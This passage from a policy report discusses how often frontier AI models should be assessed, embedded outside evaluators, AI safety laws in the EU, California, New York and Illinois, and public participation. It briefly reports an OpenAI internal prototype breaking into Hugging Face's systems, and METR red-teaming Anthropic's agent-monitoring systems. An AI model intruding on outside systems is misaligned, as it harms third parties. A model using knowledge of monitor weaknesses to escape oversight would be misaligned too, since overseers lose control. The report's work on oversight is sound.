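| Event-based, after an agreed trigger | Directs scarce evaluators to where the risk has changed | Relies on the developer to report the event, which may itself be the harm |
| Unannounced, when the evaluator chooses | Gives a better view of normal practice | Hard to organise at short notice, with vetting, equipment and staff to arrange |
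| Continuous | Leaves no gaps, and evaluators get to know the systems | Costs the most, and evaluators may lose their independence |

Both early embedded assessments of frontier developers belong near the top or in the middle of the table. In March 2026, METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The visit was ad hoc, with a second only tentatively planned. METR found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, which is good evidence that even a short visit can be worthwhile. But Anthropic's systems have kept changing, so the findings become less informative about them every month.

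After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. This event-based assessment illustrates both weaknesses in the table. The evaluators arrived after the harm, and an agreement to call them in at the first sign of trouble might not have brought them any sooner, because the people in charge had not recognised the signs from May as trouble.

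The length of a visit matters as well as its timing. A fixed period is easier to plan and staff, but evaluators may have to stop just as they find something. OpenAI's investigation was meant to take two days on site but took six because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about earlier drafts of the report. Charnock and colleagues also consider a flexible period that would end when the evaluators had enough evidence to answer agreed questions. This suits unfamiliar problems better, but the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

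Charnock and colleagues conclude that the pace of AI progress already justifies continuous assessment. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after important events, but only as a step towards a permanent presence. Unannounced checks could supplement scheduled ones, though they add little where a developer couldn't easily make what the evaluators examine look better than it is.

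### Inspectors who stay on site

Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment with resident inspection in three other industries. In American meat production, a federal inspector must be continuously present while animals are slaughtered for human food. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every U.S. nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Surprise visits are common in other fields, including checks on nuclear materials, drug factories and British restaurant kitchens.

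The comparison shows that companies can operate with outsiders permanently on site, even where secrets and security matter a great deal. The argument for having them there is in one respect stronger for AI, because a reactor's design changes slowly, while an AI developer may give its staff a new model, or give an old model new permissions, in any week.

The argument is weaker in another respect. Meat inspectors know what a diseased carcass looks like, and the law stops the production line if they are absent, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to look for and at present mostly have access because the developer invited them. Without agreed tests or authority, evaluators who were always present would still give the public much less protection than the word "inspector" suggests. The banking rule may be the most useful model, since it reserves the most expensive form of supervision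 for the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. For AI, that would mean resident evaluators at the few companies training the most capable models and periodic visits at the rest.

### The case against constant assessment

The most obvious objection to frequent assessment is the resources it takes. Developers have to vet evaluators, provide secure equipment and take engineers, lawyers and security staff away from other work. Constant automated monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI. But some of this burden falls if assessment becomes routine, because a permanent team needs setting up only once and evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues. Preparing before the final training run, as Campos and colleagues recommend, also leaves less to do when delay is most expensive.

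Developers also have to consider how much a missed problem could disrupt their work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and by late August its largest planned run was still on hold. One incident doesn't prove that constant assessment is worth the expense, and embedded evaluators might not have prevented this one, but it does show that missing a problem can be expensive too.

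The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for them than for developers. An evaluator who sits permanently in one company is not available to test another company's model before release. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says independent evaluators already lack the time and access to test models rigorously. Rising demand may eventually produce more evaluators, but training them takes longer than the intervals discussed here.

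For now, it makes sense to concentrate people where the margin is smallest. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that approach or have reached a danger threshold, which is also where the formula gives the shortest intervals. Apollo Research argues that outside organisations can pool rare expertise, such as how to detect a scheming model, and spread it across several developers. It adds that this works only if such assessments become normal practice, not a one-off arrangement with a single willing company.

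A third worry is that frequent tests will be shallow. Anthropic gave this reason for moving from a three-month to a six-month limit. Outside evaluators can also be short of time. Some have had less than a week with a model before release, while others have had more than 20 working days, enough to design their own tests, fix faults and run them again. But under continuous assessment, evaluators can spend two months on one difficult question and follow up whatever they find, rather than repeat the same set of tests.

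A developer could also run quick automated tests on every checkpoint and begin a full assessment when scores jump or the formula's margin is running out. The quick tests will miss abilities that only careful elicitation brings out, so the full assessment still needs a deadline, whatever their results.

Finally, evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess. Someone who has shared an office with a developer's staff for a year, and relies on them for access, may find it awkward to publish a damaging conclusion. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator's coworkers who don't work at the developer should regularly review the findings. Rules on later employment can help too. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded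 assessments*, and included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the arrangements. To protect independence, a cooling-off period needs to cover jobs at the company under assessment, because an evaluator might go easy on a future employer. A ban on joining the company's competitors protects its secrets but doesn't address that risk.

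## What do laws and codes require on timing and outside involvement?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none of these laws sets a maximum time between assessments of a model. They set dates for paperwork and leave the timing of tests to the developer's framework. The European Union's stricter code of practice requires a full assessment before release and an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. It also requires outsiders to test models, with two exemptions. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and need not test a model.

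These texts differ in legal force. California's SB 53 is a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act, which is a law. California's AB 1 is a bill introduced on 7 December 2026. The federal Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that has not been introduced in Congress.

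### The EU code of practice (voluntary code under a law)

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for these models, sets out one way to meet the duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to revise the threshold because hundreds of models might pass it within a few years.

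Companies that sign the code assess a model at two depths. The lighter tests, which can be automatic, run throughout the model's life at "appropriate trigger points". The company chooses these points and must describe and justify them in its framework. It might define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses on each answer, or which tools it can use. This list covers the improvements that a training-compute trigger misses, but a company could justify using only one or two items from it. The lighter tests also don't have to meet the code's standard for elicitation, so a low score on them is weak evidence of safety.

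A full assessment is much more demanding. The company must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and start again. The decision must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, much like the terms E and r in the formula for a safe interval. At a minimum, the company must do all this before it places the model on the European market, although it may reuse earlier work that still applies.

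Market release is therefore the only fixed date. The code forbids a company to continue developing or using a model unless the company has found the risks acceptable, which requires some judgement before release, but the code sets no date for it. Under the code, an internal model like the prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems might never get a full assessment unless one of the lighter tests gave cause for concern.

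After release, the company must keep its Model Report up to date. In this report, it explains to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model has new tools, an incident has occurred, or better test methods have cast doubt on the old results. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

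For a company's most capable models on the market, the code also sets a limit of six months between reports, very close to the 5.9 months that the formula gives if models keep improving at their current pace. Each update must draw on a full assessment, so this is a stronger commitment than a publication deadline alone. But a company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The first exemption is sensible for a model that the company has left alone, provided that someone has checked that nothing has changed.

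The company must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must do this every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt, and record any failures and the reasons for them.

#### Independent evaluators and their exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the code contains the most specific rule on outside testing of any described here. In addition to running its own tests, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach their conclusions free of its control. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which would rule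 out many of the rushed pre-release evaluations that evaluators have had to accept.

A company need not involve outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. This exemption keeps scarce evaluators from having to test near-copies. However, once the company has assessed an exempt model and filed its report, the wording appears to let that model serve as the reference for the next one. Small increases could add up over several releases without an outsider testing any of them, although the code asks for a wide safety margin where measurements are uncertain.

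The other exemption applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may often be able to use this exemption in good faith. They must justify it to the AI Office, but a company that publishes only a summary of its report could leave the public unaware that no outsider took part.

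After release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The code does not require outside evaluators to work inside the company, though some developers have arranged this voluntarily.

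#### Affected people

The code gives people who might be harmed a much weaker role than expert evaluators, and a company could follow it without consulting any member of the public. When a company gathers background information on a risk, it can use "community consultations", surveys or interviews with laypeople. These are only examples, and the company may choose another listed method, such as web searches, if that suits the risk. Frequent dialogue with affected people is one of eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release.

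The framework must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders such as governments influence the decision to go ahead. As with the Seoul commitments, a company that gives outsiders no influence can comply by saying so.

#### What the AI Office sees, what the public sees, and who enforces it

The AI Office gets far more than the public does. Companies must send it their unredacted framework within five business days of approving the framework, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. National security law is the only permitted reason for redacting the Model Report. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days to send the full report if it sends an interim version first. The full report must include all test results relevant to the risk, how the company elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and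 outputs from each relevant test. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and an outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

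The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect of these powers depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to challenge what companies send it. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who led its drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how diligent the office is, because companies can file their Model Reports privately.

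### California's SB 53 (law)

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

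A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties, and how it reviews its assessments before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company. The company chooses when to test, but if it promises a test every three months, that promise becomes legally binding. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, such as ones that promise testing "as appropriate", which commits them to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues had already found plenty of vague wording before the law took effect.

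The law requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires some of what Anthropic does in its changelog. A developer can still weaken a promise, though, and the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. It must also state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a developer that involved none can say so. Readers can still use this statement to compare companies and ask why one used outside evaluators and another did not. But the law doesn't specify whether "extent" means the number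 of evaluators, their access, the time they had or their influence on the decision to deploy.

SB 53 also covers models that only staff use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The developer must tell the office about that schedule in writing but doesn't need its consent. The duty covers "any assessment" the company has made and doesn't require a new one every three months, so a company that assessed its internal models once a year would have little to report in between.

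Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy is reasonable for details about an unreleased model's weaknesses, but the law does not even require the state to publish how many summaries it received or how often each company sent them. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on serious safety incidents, with the information combined and the names removed.

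Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, so one that claimed to test regularly but did no testing could face legal consequences if this were discovered.

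### New York's RAISE Act (law)

New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill was finalized, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The New Frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York closely into line with California.

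The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word. It requires the same yearly framework review, transparency report at deployment and statement on third-party evaluators. As in California, developers send the state summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and these stay out of the public record.

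A developer in New York may request a reasonable schedule other than three months, but the state office has to agree to it, whereas California lets the developer decide. A New York official can therefore ask why a company needs six months when its models improve so quickly. The duty still covers only assessments that the company has already made. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which could discourage vague promises if the office insists on it.

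That office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. They must also file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, and renew it every two years. MultiState notes that the department may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for test dates or more detail about evaluators without passing another law. A company that fails to publish or send a required document, or breaks its own framework, can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the publicity would probably do more damage than the fine.

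### Illinois's SB 315 (law)

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. NYU Stern describes a fierce lobbying campaign by technology companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an equivalent audit. It also reports that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law and that the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

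The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is similar to SB 53. Developers must publish a framework starting in 2028. They must also publish a transparency report at each deployment, with machine-readable risk summaries so that others can check claims more easily. Summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The wording suggests that the state agency must agree to the alternative schedule, but it is less clear than New York's because "agreed upon by the Agency" could refer to the written updates instead.

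A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents, but the company may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying.

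The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The state also receives the redacted copy, so the auditor may have seen information that the regulator has not.

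Illinois will require Anthropic and its rivals to undergo a yearly audit, similar to the review Anthropic had already promised. This should solve part of the problem with dates, because the auditor can check internal records of when tests took place.

The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. If the framework requires a test every three months, the auditor can report a late one, but a company whose framework sets no interval could test too rarely and still pass. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible or the model is safe, so a clean audit doesn't show that the model is safe. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an audit firm that wants repeat business some reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

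*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three state laws appear to form a coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit. This is a good description of what a company faces if it falls under all three, but the parts don't necessarily work together. For instance, the laws don't require the Illinois auditor to report to New York's office or to check whether the schedule a company chose in California was reasonable.

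### California's new bills (bills)

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would address several of these weaknesses. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. One such threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

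In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower size threshold of 10^25 operations. He strongly supports it, provided lawmakers fix some technical problems. The state's Attorney General and some individual researchers at OpenAI also back the bill, but it had only just entered the legislature in December 2026 and may change substantially.

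The two changes that matter most here are that it would require an assessment before internal use and have the state assign the evaluators. The first would set a deadline that none of the existing laws set. The second would stop developers from choosing a friendly evaluator, which both the EU code and Illinois's law allow. Neither change would guarantee good tests, and the state would have to find evaluators in the same small pool as everyone else.

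A second, more aggressive bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so.

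### The federal draft (draft)

A federal law could override some of this. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Dunne says the draft essentially takes the approach of California, New York and Illinois and makes it federal. Newsweek reports that it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years after enactment. As written, it could conflict with some of the testing and control rules in California's new bills.

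Dunne reports that President Trump had already threatened, in a December 2025 executive order, to withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflict with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

The federal draft would give developers one set of rules in place of a growing patchwork, which is a benefit if the rules are good enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law would be too weak as a federal standard. The expert report that helped shape SB 53, which the group cites, warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient". When one state passes a modest law, other states can still go further, which they could not do if the same law were passed federally and barred stricter state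 rules. Three years is also very long compared with the assessment intervals that current progress calls for.

### What these rules would mean for one company

Suppose a company releases a model in January, starts using a much stronger one internally in March, and releases it in November. Under the EU code, the AI Office would get a Model Report in January, with a rough outline of the company's plans, and normally an update on the January model by July. The stronger model would undergo light tests at points the company had chosen. Its full assessment would be due by November, after staff had used it for eight months.

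SB 53 would require the company to publish transparency reports in January and November. In between, the company would send the state summaries of any internal-use assessments, every three months or on its own schedule. Illinois's auditor might visit during those eight months, but would check whether the company had kept its promises. None of these rules would guarantee that an outsider tested the stronger model before staff began to rely on it. AB 1 would at least require the company to assess the model before March.

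Much of this delay results from the wording of a few terms. The EU code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office can object if a company's trigger points clearly don't meet that definition. But a dispute would depend on expert judgement and could take longer than the interval in question. SB 53 has no such definition of "reasonable schedule", and the developer makes the first decision about what is reasonable. The Attorney General might challenge a schedule of once every two years, but once every six months would be much harder to challenge, even though it halves the number of summaries.

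A California developer explains in its own framework when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. It also has some freedom to interpret "extensively" when it describes how it reviews models before extensive internal use. In Europe, many duties depend on whether a change is "material". A company that interpreted these words in its own favor could go a long time without a new assessment and without clearly breaking a rule.

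### Flexible or fixed?

One argument for flexible duties is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. The formula for a safe interval partly supports this, because the interval shrinks when progress speeds up, and a legislature that had written "six months" into law might need a year to correct it. A fixed schedule can also waste effort on models far below any danger level, or lead teams to run shallow tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month limit.

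*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, develops this argument. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The writers propose trusting companies to design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and having the government check their claims. They think the law's effects will depend on how California implements it, including how detailed the state expects frameworks to be. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another works at Anthropic.

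This approach is reasonable, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Its reporting rules give the state company-written summaries but give neither the state nor outside evaluators access to the models. The Carnegie report partly acknowledges this by calling for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until then, a flexible schedule mostly means that companies decide when to assess their models and the state learns about it afterward.

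The argument for fixed duties is that a company under commercial pressure should not set its own deadlines. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 and dropped its compute trigger in 2026 without needing permission. Even if its reasons were good, a company with worse reasons could do the same, and under SB 53 it would only have to publish a justification. A fixed limit is also easy to enforce, because an official can check whether a deadline was met without scientific expertise, while deciding what is "appropriate" takes experts the government may not have.

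Legislators can combine a fixed interval with a duty to act sooner if something important changes. The EU code does this with a six-month limit, which is better than either rule alone. New York's approval rule is also a good compromise that imposes little burden, because it allows exceptions without letting developers grant their own. A regulator could set the maximum interval in regulations and shorten it as models improve, so the legislature would not have to guess the right number years ahead. The most important missing requirement is an assessment at a fixed point before internal use, which a law could impose without choosing any number of months.

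CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. On timing and outside involvement, the table shows much less agreement.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code under a law; the Commission can enforce the law since August 2026 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Law, takes effect January 2027 | Law, takes effect January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
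| When to assess | Light tests at points the company chooses; full assessment before release | When the company's framework requires it, with a summary due by deployment | Same as California | Same as California |
| When to renew | Every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions, and after material changes; framework every 12 months | Framework yearly; no interval for models | Same as California | Same as California |
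| Who outside must take part | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Nobody, but the company must disclose how far third parties were involved | Same as California | An independent auditor, yearly, to check compliance |
| What goes to the regulator | Framework and Model Report, almost entirely unredacted | Internal-use summaries every three months or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same, apparently with the state's agreement; also the redacted audit report |
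| What the company publishes | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and a transparency report at each deployment | Same, with a framework that goes into detail | Same as California, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report |

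## Which outsiders have a stake, and what makes consulting them meaningful?

External stakeholders include both a virologist who reviews a test of a model's weapons capabilities and a resident whose tap water depends on a pumping station that could be hacked. Consulting one doesn't replace consulting the other, because the virologist can tell a developer that it has misjudged a danger, while the resident can say whether she is willing to live with it. Consulting either of them is meaningful only if the answer could still change what the developer does.

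Most companies that build AI consult the people who use or buy their products, usually too late to change much. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the general public how chatbots should behave, with some modest effects, but they did not ask how much severe risk is acceptable.

### Who the outsiders are

| Group | What they can contribute | What the developer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as virologists | Which steps towards a harm are hard, and whether a model makes them easier | A precise question, enough detail to answer it, and an accurate account of their advice |
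| External evaluators | Tests and reviews by people who don't work for the developer | Access, time and independence |
| Governments | Intelligence about attackers, legal authority and emergency planning | Early warning and a full account of the risk |
| Businesses that build on the model | How it behaves with their tools, data and customers | Notice of changes and of known dangers |
| Users | Failures and unexpected uses in daily life | Honest information and a way to report problems |
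| Workers who label data, test models or work alongside them | First-hand knowledge of how the work is really done | Fair pay, protection from disturbing material and respect for their right to organise |
| People whom the model may harm although they never use it | What a failure would do to them, and how much risk they will accept | A say before the decision, a route for complaints and help to repair any damage |

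A developer has a commercial reason to listen to businesses and users, but much less reason to listen to people who never use the model and pay it nothing. These people still have a strong claim to a say, because they bear the model's risks without having chosen them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines stakeholders in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) as people or groups whose rights or interests a company's AI activities could harm. Its examples include people whose private data is used to train a system and workers whose employer uses one to monitor them. A virologist whom the developer hires for her knowledge is not a stakeholder in this sense, so a company that consulted only experts might get excellent advice without engaging any stakeholders.

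Clearer terms would help readers notice this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) proposes "expert involvement" for consulting specialists who don't represent affected communities. It reserves "participatory development" for work that affected people help shape, including those who never use the system. It has separate terms for civil society's part in development or rule-making, and for public audits and enforcement.

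Experts and laypeople also find different problems when they test a model. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) explain that expert red-teamers simulate sophisticated attacks, while members of the public find failures and unusual uses that experts may not think of, such as problems specific to a language or culture. This position paper doesn't compare the two groups experimentally, but the difference is plausible. However, members of the public are unlikely to find the missing step in a weapons protocol, and they shouldn't be asked to look for it.

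Severe risks make it hard to say who should speak for the people a model may harm. A company that builds a system to screen job applicants can consult some applicants, but if a model might help someone start a pandemic, everyone alive is at risk. The developer then has to rely on representatives, such as elected governments, civil society groups or a random sample of citizens. A government represents only its own country, and a campaign group may represent mainly its members, so no single choice is enough for a model used worldwide.

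### Degrees of influence

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. The ladder has eight rungs, and citizens have more power over the result at each higher rung.

Officials use the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, to win people's support or to "cure" them, and neither is participation. In one of her examples, a father complained to a local agency after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died. The agency's board invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital.

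Arnstein calls the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. People may receive information, give opinions or even sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In a partnership they can negotiate, and on the two highest rungs they hold most of the votes or run the programme.

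Arnstein knew that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single group with a single opinion. She also designed the ladder to be provocative, and "tokenism" is a harsh label for an honest consultation. But she thought that informing and consulting people could be legitimate first steps. She objected to officials who stopped there and claimed that the public had taken part.

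The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, describes four levels of engagement in its workbook *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024): inform, consult, partner and empower. It rates people's agency as low at the first two because the project team chooses the topics and makes the decisions. Partners help set the agenda, and empowered participants make decisions themselves.

The workbook illustrates the upper levels with a city that wants AI to plan its bus routes. If the city partners with residents, they help decide in focus groups which of the system's effects deserve attention. If it empowers them, it recruits a citizens' jury to gather evidence and draft a roadmap for the design. The workbook recommends more involvement for projects that could do more damage, and by that standard frontier AI would call for a great deal of involvement.

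In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) distinguish four levels of participation by how much of the project is open to change: consulting people about their preferences, including them in discussion of fixed options, collaborating with them on new options, and letting them own the process. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, use the first three in a toolkit for companies. They compare consultation to ordinary user research. Inclusion lets outsiders influence the product, and collaboration is a long partnership in which they help decide its scope and purpose.

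Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. Only eight projects involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model itself, for example its features or decision thresholds. All 80 let them influence the user interface. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. The leaders of these projects had chosen participatory methods, so the average AI project probably gives outsiders less influence.

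On these scales, a developer that publishes its safety framework is informing people, and one that asks biologists to comment on a draft is consulting them. Giving an advisory board the power to recommend a delay but not impose one is placation. If residents' representatives had to agree to a risk threshold before the developer could adopt it, that would be partnership.

More power for outsiders isn't always better. Delgado and colleagues say that ownership need not be the goal of every project. It would be foolish to let a citizens' jury design the system that isolates a dangerous model from the internet, but the jury could still have a great deal of influence over which risks justify isolating it.

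### Six tests of meaningful engagement

Outsiders can improve a decision only if it is still open and they understand the choice. The right people have to take part, and they must be able to say things the developer doesn't want to hear. The developer then has to take their views into account, record what effect they had, and tell the participants. These conditions give six tests: timing, information, selection, freedom to disagree, a recorded effect and a reply.

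Suppose a developer plans a June release for a model that is unusually good at hacking. The developer wants to hear from the engineers who run a city's water supply and from the residents who drink the water.

In January the developer can still postpone the release, restrict the model to vetted customers, or give water companies time to fix their systems. By late May it may be able to do little more than improve the wording of a warning. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where residents demanded to know why they had not helped write a proposal. The director replied that the proposal was only a request for planning money and that residents would be deeply involved later. A reader can judge whether a developer consulted people early enough by checking which decisions were still open when the consultation began.

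Residents also need to know their options. Arnstein reports that in survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and she thought they might have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was possible. In the water example, a developer that asks "Which of these two warnings is clearer?" won't learn whether residents want the model released. Residents need a plain account of what the model can do, how long the water might be off, what stronger safeguards would cost, and what would happen if the developer waited, but they don't need instructions for an attack. The engineers may need more technical detail, under a confidentiality agreement.

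Fair selection means the developer doesn't just pick people it expects to agree with it. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, project leaders chose the participants, and one interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". For the water consultation, an independent body could draw residents at random and add people who depend heavily on clean water, such as dialysis patients. Hollanek and colleagues recommend paying outside participants for their time, and the Turing Institute's workbook adds childcare and transport. Without this support, a random draw may still end up with only people who can spare a day.

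AI companies may be tempted to simulate public consultation with a language model. Delgado and colleagues found researchers already using such models to generate artificial data about users. A simulation might help a developer draft better questions, but it can't consent on anyone's behalf, and a developer that used its own model would in effect be consulting itself.

Outsiders who are free to disagree must also be free to reject the whole plan. Hollanek and colleagues ask companies how their process allows for disagreement, and whether people could refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. Their example is a company that decided not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. In the water case, a utility that gets cheap security software from the developer might hesitate to criticise the developer. An independent chair, anonymous comments and the inclusion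 of "don't release the model" as an option would help.

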